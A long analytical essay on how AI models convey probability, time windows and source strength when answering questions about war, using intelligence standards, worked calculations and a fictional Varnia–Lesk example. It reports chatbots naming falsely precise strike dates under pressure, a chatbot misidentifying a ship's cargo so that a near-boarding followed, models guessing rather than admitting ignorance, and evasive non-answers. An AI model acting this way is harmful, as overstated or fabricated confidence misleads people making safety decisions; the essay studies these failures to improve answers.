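Overconfidence and false precision also need different remedies. If events that a model rates at 90% happen only 70% of the time, the developer needs to lower such probabilities towards 70%. Rounding does nothing here, because 90% is already round. If a model gives 63.7% but its answers vary widely when the question is reworded, the assistant should give a range instead, because moving the figure closer to 50% would not remove the false precision.

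## How should an answer say when something might happen?

A forecast with no date can't be checked, though a date can be falsely precise, just as a percentage can. Li and colleagues gave models news up to March 1, 2026, and asked whether the US Navy might start escorting merchant ships. The question had no end date, so they counted the event only if it happened before they finished writing on March 18. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records the launch of an American escort operation in the Strait of Hormuz on May 3. A 70% forecast that looked poor in March would therefore have looked good in May.

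Without a time window, opposite forecasts can both be right. If two countries have a steady 1% chance of going to war each year, the chance is 63% over a century and under 0.1% over a month. "War is likely" is true for the century and "there is almost no chance of war" is true for the month, so a writer who can choose the period afterwards can claim to have been right whatever happens.

### What official guidance requires

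ODNI wants analysts to address timing as well as likelihood, but ICD 203 has no bands for time and uses the phrase "near-term outcomes" without defining it.

Some other countries do define their terms. The table compares the Lithuanian intelligence services' *National Threat Assessment 2026* with the Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Intelligence Outlook 2023*.

| Term | Lithuania | Denmark |
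|---|---|---|
| very short term | – | a few months |
| short term | 0–6 months | 0–2 years |
| near term | 6 months–2 years | – |
| medium term | 3–5 years | 2–5 years |
| long term | 6–10 years | 5–10 years |

An attack fifteen months away is "short term" in Denmark's glossary and "near term" in Lithuania's, where the near term begins after the short term ends. Few readers would guess this without the glossaries, which define the writers' terms, but most would probably ignore them, as most readers ignored the linked table of probability terms in Wintle and colleagues' experiment.

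"Imminent" is even less reliable. A US Justice Department white paper leaked in 2013 discussed when the government could lawfully kill an American who was a senior al-Qaeda leader. It argued that such a person could pose an "imminent" threat without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Most people would take the word to mean that an attack was hours or days away.

The Australian Government's *Current National Terrorism Threat Level* gives both a probability and a time period. "Probable" means a greater than 50% chance of an attack or attack planning in Australia in the next twelve months. At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* announcing the rise to that level, Mike Burgess, head of the domestic intelligence agency ASIO, said it did not mean that he expected an imminent attack. The two statements are compatible because a 50% chance over a year, spread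 evenly, is less than a 6% chance in any given month.

The Australian definition is looser about what counts as the event. Rintoul reports in *Tony Burke says country’s terror threat level system under review* that ASIO had disrupted 31 major plots since 2014, including 14 in the latest six months. If a disrupted plot counts as attack planning, more planning within a year is almost certain, so "greater than 50%" is true but uninformative. Burgess argued that the threat level "does not tell the full story".

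### Converting between windows

A forecaster can convert a probability for one period into probabilities for others by making an assumption about the *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that the event occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. The simplest assumption is that this rate is a constant, λ.

Divide a period of length t into n equal parts. When the parts are short, the chance of no attack in any one of them is about 1 − λt/n, so the chance of no attack in the whole period is about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−λt). The chance of an attack by time t is therefore

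P(by t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

Suppose the chance of an attack within 12 months is 30%. Then exp(−12λ) = 0.70, and λ = −ln(0.70)/12, or about 0.0297 per month. The same rate gives these probabilities:

| Window | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| any given day | 0.1% |
| 1 week | 0.7% |
| 1 month | 2.9% |
| 3 months | 8.5% |
| 6 months | 16% |
| 12 months | 30% |
| 24 months | 51% |

The two-year figure is 51% rather than 60% because the second year's 30% applies only if no attack came in the first: 30% + (70% × 30%) = 51%. The short windows matter more to most people who ask an assistant. Someone planning a one-week visit might cancel on hearing "30%", although the chance of an attack that week is under 1% if the rate is constant.

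A forecast with a fixed end date should fall as the date approaches. If the chance of an attack by December 31 is 30% on January 1, and nothing happens to change the rate, the forecast should be 8.5% on October 1. An assistant that still answers 30% in October has implicitly quadrupled the rate. A forecast for "the next twelve months" can stay at 30% for years because the window moves forward every day, but a screenshot of it is of little use unless it shows when the assistant gave the answer.

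### Deadlines, build-ups and talks

The hazard rate for war is rarely constant. An army may be able to stay in position for only a few months, and an ultimatum can concentrate the danger in a few days. Talks may lower the rate while they last and raise it if they fail. When the rate varies, λt in the formula becomes the sum of the hazard rate over the period. In each row below, the chance of an attack over the year is still 30%.

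| Assumption | First month | First three months | Remaining nine months, if no attack so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant rate | 3% | 8.5% | 23% |
| build-up: rate five times as high for three months | 7% | 20% | 12.5% |
| deadline: half the year's hazard falls in two weeks of the first month | 17% | 20% | 13% |
| talks: no risk for three months | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The chance for the first month could be anywhere from zero to 17%, so an assistant shouldn't convert a one-year forecast into a one-month forecast without saying how it assumes the risk is spread over the year.

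On January 5, Polymarket's traders priced a US strike on Iran at 18% by the end of that month, 28% by the end of March and 35% by the end of June. At a constant rate, the January price would imply 48% by the end of March and 74% by the end of June. Treated as probabilities, the three prices imply a daily hazard that falls from about 0.8% in January to 0.2% in February and March and 0.1% from April to June. The traders apparently thought that the danger would soon pass if nothing happened.

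Deadlines also change, and fighting can resume before they expire. On March 21, President Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the Strait of Hormuz or face attacks on its energy infrastructure. He postponed the attacks by five days on March 23 and by another ten on March 26, according to Xinhua. In June the two countries signed a memorandum giving them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. The United States struck Iran again on June 26 and July 8, well before the 60 days ended. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) describes the July strikes as retaliation for Iranian attacks on commercial ships. When the negotiating window closed on August 17, Trump's next major step was economic pressure rather than bombing. A forecast that placed most of the risk just after August 17 would have missed the fighting in June and July.

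### Do forecasts change enough with the window?

People often give nearly the same probability that an event will happen over different periods. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test by Barbara Mellers, who asked forecasters whether Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall. Ordinary forecasters gave it a 40% chance of falling within three months and 41% within six. Those figures imply that if the government survived the first three months, it had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. If the risk stayed constant, a 40% chance over three months would become 64% over six.

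Superforecasters gave 15% for the shorter period and 24% for the longer one, close to the 28% that a constant rate implies. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted that most people would ignore the time frame and instead answer the easier question of how strong the case for the regime's fall was.

Intelligence reports can have the same problem. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Intelligence Outlook 2025* uses information up to December 2, 2025. It calls the war in Ukraine "likely to continue beyond 2025", when only four weeks of the year were left, and says the war will "likely continue to tie up Russian resources through 2026". If "likely" means 70% in the second forecast, and the chance of the war ending is the same each week, the war had about a 97% chance of lasting the first four weeks. American peace efforts may have made those weeks unusually uncertain, but using one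 word for both periods probably made the first forecast sound much less certain than it should have.

Language models have made the more basic mistake of giving forecasts for different years that can't all be true. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast quantities that can move in only one direction, such as sports records, and some forecasts for later years moved the wrong way. Those models are now very old and the questions weren't about war, so the result doesn't show how often current assistants make this mistake.

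Telling a model to think about time may not help much. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a "Time Decomposition" prompt that improved the Brier score by only 0.008, a difference that could easily be chance. But the questions closed within weeks, which left little time to divide up, and the researchers measured accuracy rather than whether forecasts for different time windows were consistent with each other.

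A simple check is to ask an assistant, in one request, for the chance of an attack by each of three dates. The probability must never fall as the date gets later. If it barely rises, the assistant should be able to explain why most of the risk comes before the first date.

### Four chatbots and the date of a strike

Three days before the war, The Jerusalem Post (2026) asked four chatbots to name "exactly what day the US will attack Iran" and pressed them to narrow their answers. After the strikes began on February 28, posts claiming that Grok had predicted the date spread quickly on X, whose owner, Elon Musk, also owns the company that makes Grok. The Jerusalem Post then published all four answers together.

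| Chatbot | First answer | Later answer | Error in later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | February 28 | February 28 | none |
| ChatGPT | March 1 | March 3 | 3 days late |
| Gemini | a list of triggers, no date | evening of March 4 to evening of March 6 | 4–6 days late |
| Claude | refused to give a date | March 7 or 8 | 7–8 days late |

Grok's correct date is weak evidence of skill. Together, the chatbots named every date from February 28 to March 8 except March 2, so a strike on almost any day in that period would have matched one of their answers. If an attack had been certain to fall on one of the 18 days from February 26 to March 15, with each day equally likely, one randomly chosen date would have had a 6% chance of being right. The chatbots' eight dates would have had a 44% chance of including the right one. Many other people were presumably asking chatbots the same question, and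 few would have posted a wrong answer.

Grok's forecast was also conditional on the Geneva talks failing to produce a meaningful breakthrough. If no strike had come, Grok's defenders could have cited the mediators' reports of progress to argue that the condition hadn't been met. The answer also gave no probability for February 28, so nobody can tell whether it meant that a strike that day was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than one the next day.

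All four final answers fell within eight days of the strikes, which is less impressive given that the question assumed an attack was coming and public reports already pointed to those weeks. On February 19, Trump had given Iran 10 to 15 days to make a deal, which put the deadline between March 1 and March 6. ChatGPT and Gemini relied on this deadline, and the strikes came just before it. According to an Israeli defense official, planners had set the date weeks earlier. That date was secret, so the chatbots had to estimate it from the public timetable.

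The newspaper concluded that the chatbots became more specific under pressure even though the situation had not become clearer. OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats this as a misinformation risk. However, the test had no control, and some later answers came from different settings. ChatGPT and Gemini ran long research tasks, while Grok used a test version with four agents. The extra detail may therefore have come partly from more research, although ChatGPT's research moved its date further from the right one.

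Claude's answers show that naming a single date can obscure how unlikely an event is on that date. Before choosing the weekend of March 7 and 8, Claude had given a limited strike a probability of 40% to 45% and called early to mid-March the most dangerous period. Even if the full 45% had been spread evenly over the first 15 days of March, the chance of a limited strike that weekend would have been only 6%, so "probably not that weekend" would have summarized the forecast more fairly than the date did.

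### How long would the war last?

Li and colleagues also asked their models how the war might end and how long that would take. They read all the replies and summarized each model's main prediction at different stages.

| Model | Forecast on February 27–28 | Forecast on March 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | tactical de-escalation in 1–4 weeks, interim framework in 1–3 months | first meaningful de-escalation in 2–4 weeks, then a frozen conflict |
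| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | from intense combat to a ceasefire framework in 2–8 weeks | formal framework in 6–12 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | decisive period of 2–4 weeks, transfer of power in 1–3 months | high-intensity pressure for 4–8 weeks, end of hostilities in 3–6 months |
| Qwen and Kimi | military de-escalation and political transition in 2–6 weeks | de-escalation in 4–8 weeks, then a frozen conflict |

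The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on April 8, five and a half weeks after the war began. If that counts as de-escalation, the first ranges from Claude, Qwen and Kimi included it, while those from GPT-5.4 and Gemini ended too early. On March 6, when the ceasefire was nearly five weeks away, Qwen and Kimi's new range included it and GPT-5.4's ended just before it.

The forecasts look worse as predictions of when the war would end. The June memorandum came about 15 weeks after March 6, later than the 6–12 weeks Claude forecast for a formal framework, and on July 8 Trump said the ceasefire "is over". The war was still going on in early December, long after the 3–6 months Gemini forecast. The predictions of a frozen conflict came closer, although the summer's strikes did not fit that description. An assistant asked when a war will end should therefore say whether "end"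 means a ceasefire, a signed agreement or a lasting stop to the fighting.

None of the ranges in the summary came with a probability. "2–8 weeks" could mean that the fighting was almost certain to stop by then, or only that it was more likely than not to stop. The difference is greatest for long wars. Suppose a forecaster gives a war an even chance of ending within six weeks. If the chance of it ending stays the same each week, the chance that it lasts 40 weeks, as this one did, is about 1%.

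But the forecaster may not know what kind of war it is. Suppose a short war and a long war are equally likely, and that a short war has even odds of ending within two weeks and a long one within 30. The chance that the war ends within six weeks is still about 50%, but the chance that it lasts more than 40 weeks is now 20%. An assistant that gives only the most likely range leaves out the possibility of a long war, which could matter a lot to someone deciding whether to store belongings or sell a house.

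### Taiwan and 2027

A well-known date can also refer to a different event from the one a person is asking about. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate that the Chinese threat to Taiwan was manifest "in the next six years". Many people took this to mean that China might invade by 2027. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told the Chinese military to be ready by 2027 to invade successfully. He added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year.

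Burns's date was for a capability, while an invasion also requires a decision to use it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that China has an 80% chance of being ready in time for an invasion in 2027. If it is ready, there is a 5% chance that its leaders order one that year, and if it isn't, a 1% chance. The chance of an invasion in 2027 is then

(0.80 × 5%) + (0.20 × 1%) = 4.2%

An assistant that reported the 80% as the chance of war would be wrong by a factor of 19.

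In its 2025 report, the Danish Defence Intelligence Service distinguishes between China's capability and its intent. It describes a worst case in which China could be prepared "within a few years" to fight a regional war in the Taiwan Strait. It also says that China aims to force reunification with Taiwan, but that neither China nor the United States wants a military confrontation with the other. It does not give a date for an invasion.

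A readiness date does not rule out an earlier attack. In February 2026 a senior US official said that the full American force for a possible attack on Iran would not be in place until mid-March, according to a Reuters report cited by The Jerusalem Post. The strikes began about two weeks before that date.

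## What goes wrong when disputed facts are stated with confidence?

People also ask assistants what is happening in a war now, such as who fired a missile, what a ship is carrying, or how many people died. The answers to these questions already exist, but they may stay disputed for years, whereas a forecast with a deadline eventually turns out right or wrong. Waiting would not have settled whether the object that Fabian reported in Israel in March was a missile or an interceptor fragment.

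Claims within one war story can have very different support. In late February a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* puts the death toll at 168, mostly children, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children. Both figures could be right, since the first counts everyone and the second only children, but an assistant that replied "120 people died" would be misreporting the estimate for children as the total death toll.

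The cause is even less certain. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found the US military had missed an intelligence analyst's note. TechSpot adds that AI targeting based on outdated information may have contributed. An assistant could easily state these four claims with the same confidence, even though the strike is established, the toll is an estimate, the missed note is an investigators' finding reported by a newspaper, and the role of AI is only a possibility.

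### Evidence, assumption and judgment

Under ICD 203, analysts should identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their quality. The factors ODNI lists include the information's age, possible deception, and the source's access to the facts, motives, possible bias and expertise. In a war, a source is often strong on some of these and weak on others. A defense ministry knows its own losses better than anyone but also has the most reason to hide them. A resident who heard an explosion can say when and where it happened but usually can't tell who fired.

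The directive also strongly encourages a *source summary statement*, a short account of how strong the sources are as a whole and which matter most. An assistant might need only one sentence, such as "Each government blames the other, and no outside investigator has reached the site."

Under a separate standard, analysts should distinguish the information they used from their assumptions and judgments. ODNI defines an assumption as something the analyst supposes to frame or support an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions.

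Suppose an assistant writes, "A's rocket hit the hospital and killed 40 people." Its information might be a health ministry's count and a video of a rocket leaving A's territory. It assumes that this rocket hit the hospital and judges that A was responsible. If a different rocket did the damage, the video no longer supports the judgment, but the count of 40 is unaffected. The reader can't tell the information from the assumption or the judgment, because the whole sentence reads as fact. "A probably fired the rocket" would at least mark the judgment, just as Kent's officer called the airfield "almost certainly" military.

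### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to intercept the ship. CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

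ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again, this time to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

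Armed personnel were preparing to board a Chinese ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when U.S. officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

The table sets each reported step beside the part of ICD 203 that bears on it most directly.

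| Reported step | Relevant standard | What the analyst should have written |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest | describing sources and methods | that a chatbot identified the cargo, and from what information |
| The chatbot concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related | separating information from judgment; analyzing alternatives | what the manifest listed, and what else the material could be |
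| The analyst used AI to format the findings | describing sources and methods | the same account of the chatbot's role, kept in the final report |
| The military prepared to board the ship | explaining uncertainty | how likely the identification was to be right, and what it depended on |

None of these entries would have shown that the chatbot was wrong. The first probably comes closest, because an officer who reads that a chatbot identified the cargo is likely to ask somebody to check the manifest. Officials did examine the underlying intelligence, but only after the aircraft had taken off.

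It is also unclear whether ICD 203 covered this report. The directive applies to the intelligence agencies and to other units designated as part of the intelligence community. Its quality checks are periodic reviews, which may come long after someone has acted on a report. According to Schuler, CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

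Much of the story remains unconfirmed. One unnamed source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The same source said the report "almost started a war", which is one person's judgment about how China would have reacted to a boarding. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the manifest information originated, did not respond to CNN's questions.

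### Five articles, one source

An assistant that searched for this episode would find five accounts that seem to corroborate one another but all retell CNN's report. They are the accounts by ynet, Schuler and TechSpot, The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

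Some details changed in the retelling. The Jerusalem Post credits a Special Operations Command analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report, while Schuler and ynet credit officials. The Jerusalem Post also attributes the claim about the boarding party to two of CNN's four sources and the claim about the aircraft to the other two, whereas ynet attributes both claims to all four.

Counting copies as confirmation can badly inflate a probability. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a report of it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by four:

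five independent reports: 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%  
one report and four copies: 4 to 1, or 80%

An assistant should therefore trace articles back to whoever first gathered the information. Writing "several outlets report" about the ship story would be true but misleading.

The rarity of the alleged event matters too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chatbot correctly flags 95% of nuclear-related cargoes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the chance that a ship carries such a cargo was q before the chatbot looked at it, the chance after a flag is

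0.95q ÷ (0.95q + 0.01(1 − q))

If one ship in 1,000 carries such a cargo, a flagged ship has only about a 9% chance of carrying one. If other intelligence had already put the chance for this ship at one in ten, the flag raises it to 91%. The chatbot is equally accurate in both cases, so an officer deciding whether to board needs to know what grounds for suspicion existed before anyone consulted the chatbot.

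### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know a fact can admit it or guess. The firm Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, measures this with a test of factual recall in fields such as business, law, health and science. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

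At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. OpenAI's models guessed far more often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures predate the test's October revision, so they aren't strictly comparable with Google's.

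A model can also lower its rate by declining questions, and the model that gets the most questions right may still guess a lot. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description suggests, the published figures imply roughly these results:

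| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

Claude answered more questions correctly, but about a quarter of its answers that were either right or wrong were wrong, compared with about 7% of Gemini's. Gemini does better overall if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone who asks whether a bridge on the way out of a city is still standing would probably prefer "I don't know" to a guess.

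The test covers recall rather than breaking news, and an assistant that searches the web may guess less often. But searching can introduce other errors. The European Broadcasting Union found that assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to Voronoi, a data-visualization site. Those tests are at least a year old and covered news in general, so they don't give an error rate for war news today. Early accounts of an attack often conflict and change quickly, so questions about one may be harder than most.

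### Do readers notice the doubt?

A model's ordinary answers may not show readers how likely they are to be wrong, even when its internal probabilities are a good guide to its mistakes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked each of 301 people in the United States to read a chatbot's answers to 40 questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

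In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' normal explanations and scored between 0.59 and 0.60 at telling right answers from wrong ones, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same task. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so people may overestimate accuracy less in everyday use.

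In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers that opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the answers, from a median of nine words with no explanation to between 64 and 115 words. The hedges clearly affected how much people trusted the answers. The data were more than 100 times as likely if "not sure" and "somewhat sure" produced different levels of trust as if they didn't. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the difference.

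Longer explanations also raised trust (Bayes factor of 25 for long over short), but they didn't help people spot mistakes. Participants scored 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance. If this carries over to war news, five paragraphs of background on a disputed strike could make readers more likely to believe an assistant's claim about who fired, without helping them judge whether it is true.

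Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the hedge matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and they got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Such a hedge can stop a reader from repeating a false claim about a missile strike, but it doesn't identify who fired the missile.

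Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the same answer as the chatbot 82% of the time. That was often reasonable, because most of them knew little about the subjects. But Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found people relying on an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

A much larger study found that showing confidence had only small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong. Most screenshots also included a sign of high or low confidence, sources, or both.

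People who saw a high-confidence label rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for low confidence, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Before participants learned whether the answer was correct, the label affected their ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain why hedges mattered more in the first. Steyvers's participants saw many answers with different degrees of doubt and could compare them, while Warren's saw only one answer. Steyvers and colleagues also put the hedge in the sentence that gave the answer, whereas most of Warren's indicators appeared below the answer. Someone who asks an assistant a single question about a strike is more like Warren's participants. Neither experiment used war news, where people may already have a side they want to believe.

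After participants rated the answer, Warren and colleagues told them whether it was right. Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. It fell most after confident errors, so the researchers suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. But an assistant that called everything uncertain would protect its reputation but fail readers who need to know which reports are solid. ICD 203's rule against avoiding difficult judgments should apply to assistants too.

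Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In a separate survey of 1,000 people who used AI at least monthly, respondents most often checked answers by searching online or reviewing the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods.

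These findings suggest that an assistant should tell readers what it checked. If it writes that it is "85% confident that the ship carries nuclear components," readers could think it had verified the cargo. They are much less likely to think so if it writes, "CNN reports this from unnamed sources, and I found no independent confirmation."

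## What would an answer that followed the standards look like?

Developers already give their models written guidance on handling doubt, and it only partly overlaps with the intelligence standards. The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's guidance, the Model Spec, lists predictions of the future and outdated information as types of uncertainty (OpenAI, 2025). Under this guidance, an assistant should mention its doubt whenever that would or should affect what the user does, and be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm.

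By default, however, it should do this in conversational language and "avoid quantifying its uncertainty" unless the user or developer asks for numbers. The suggested wording for a guess that could well be wrong is "I think", "I believe" or "It might be". Kent would have objected to "might", and "believe" failed Wark's test of whether readers agree on what an expression means. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues also point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) that people hedge to be polite, particularly with someone of higher status, so a user could take "I think" as politeness rather than uncertainty.

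Ulmer and colleagues still want assistants to express doubt more like people do. Imprecise words suit subjects for which nobody has a precise probability, and numbers can suggest too much precision or confuse people who are less comfortable with them. These are good reasons to say "I think" in an answer about an actor's birthplace, but weaker ones in an answer about war, because the user may be deciding whether to leave a city.

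The 2025 Spec also ranks outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This suits questions with a known answer, but a 25% forecast is neither right nor wrong when the war comes or doesn't. The ranking also can't tell an assistant when to hedge, because it doesn't say how much better one outcome is than the next. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the assistant's best guess has a probability p of being right. The expected scores are

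confident answer: 4p  
hedged answer: 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

The confident answer has the higher expected score whenever p, the probability that it is right, is above 50%. If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of scoring 0, the confident answer's expected score is 8p − 4, and hedging scores higher until p reaches 83%. OpenAI adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. The Brier score avoids the problem for forecasts because it rewards honest probabilities.

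OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainties, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also drops much of the detailed style guidance. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

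*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, its account of honesty includes being "calibrated". Calibration is the right goal for forecasts, but it is measured over a large number of them. It doesn't determine whether a particular answer should say "unlikely" or "25%", what counts as an attack, or when the forecast expires.

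### From a directive to an answer

ICD 203 addresses most of what these documents leave open. The table turns its requirements into seven parts of an answer.

| Part of the answer | What ODNI asks of analysts | What an assistant should write |
|---|---|---|
| event | address the nature of the outcome | what counts as an attack and what doesn't |
| time window | address the timing | an end date instead of "soon" |
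| likelihood | use a term from the official scale | the term with a number beside it |
| basis | describe sources, gaps and key assumptions | the main evidence and its biggest weakness |
| alternative | assess other plausible hypotheses | the best competing explanation of the same facts |
| indicators | name developments that would change the judgment | one or two that the user could see in the news |
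| date | consider how old the information is | the date of the latest report it used |

Unlike most analysts, an assistant often doesn't know what its reader wants to know, but users would find it tiresome to define "attack" and set a deadline before getting an answer. OpenAI's 2025 Spec sensibly recommends that an assistant asked about colleges in Rochester answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that it can cover a different Rochester if the user meant one. An assistant can likewise choose the most likely meaning of "attack" and a useful deadline, and state both so that the user can correct them.

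"When will A attack B?" is harder to answer because it assumes that an attack is coming. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 2026 update to the Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. An assistant applying that guidance to this question would give the chance of any attack before discussing dates.

### One question, three answers

Suppose that on November 10 someone asks, "Is Varnia going to attack Lesk?" Both countries are invented. The assistant searches the web and finds the following:

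- Lesk's defense ministry says that 41,250 Varnian troops are near the border. Satellite images from November 6 show a large camp there but can't confirm the number.
- Varnia says the troops are on an exercise that ends on December 15.
- Talks between the two governments resume on November 24.
- Two of eight earlier build-ups that look comparable ended in an attack.
- Traders on a prediction market put the chance of a ground invasion by January 31 at 15%.

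A falsely precise answer might read:

> There is a 63.4% probability that Varnia will attack Lesk, most likely on December 16. Varnia has 41,250 troops on the border and will use them if the talks fail. I have high confidence in this assessment.

The assistant found nothing to support a decimal place, or even a figure above 50%, since most of the comparable build-ups ended without an attack. December 16 is the day after the exercise ends, which may be a reason to expect more danger around then, but not to predict an attack on that exact day. The troop count is one government's claim, and the sentence about what Varnia will do if the talks fail is an assumption about its intentions, but both are written as facts. Readers learn nothing about the evidence from "high confidence" and could take it to mean that the attack is even more likely.

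An evasive answer has the opposite fault:

> The situation between Varnia and Lesk is complex and evolving. Tensions could escalate, but diplomacy may still succeed. As an AI, I can't predict the future, so please follow official sources for updates.

Every sentence in this answer would be equally true whether an invasion or a peace treaty followed the next day. The answer leaves out how eight similar build-ups ended, although the assistant had that information. It also refers the user to official sources, which here are two governments that both have reasons to mislead.

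A repaired answer could read:

> An attack by January 31 is unlikely, at about 25%. I'm counting ground troops entering Lesk and air or missile strikes on it, but not the shootings that already happen along the border. I compared this build-up with eight earlier ones, two of which ended in an attack. That is a small sample, and other reasonable comparisons could give anything from about 15% to 40%. Satellite images from November 6 show a large camp, but the figure of about 41,000 troops comes only from Lesk, and I found no independent reporting on their orders. More likely, Varnia wants to put pressure on Lesk before talks resume on November 24. I'm assuming that Varnia still hopes to gain something from those talks. If it doesn't, 25% is too low. Field hospitals and fuel depots near the border would raise my estimate to about 50%. If the troops go home when the exercise ends on December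 15, I would lower it to about 5%. The latest reports I used are from November 10.

The forecast comes first because ODNI wants the main message up front. It has a deadline and a definition, so anyone can check it on February 1. Readers don't have to guess what "unlikely" means because there is a number beside it. The range of 15% to 40% shows how weak the basis is more precisely than a confidence label would. The figure "about 41,000" leaves out digits that nobody has verified.

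The sentence about the talks gives the main assumption and what follows if it is wrong. The two indicators give the user something to watch for. Their figures fit the forecast of 25%, for instance if there is a 40% chance that the hospitals and depots appear, a 50% chance that the troops go home and a 10% chance that neither happens:

0.40 × 50% + 0.50 × 5% + 0.10 × 25% = 25%

Most people who ask in passing don't want four paragraphs. For them, the assistant could write:

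> There's about a one-in-four chance that Varnia attacks Lesk by the end of January. It has troops at the border, but most build-ups like this have ended without an attack. Field hospitals near the border would be a bad sign. My information is from November 10.

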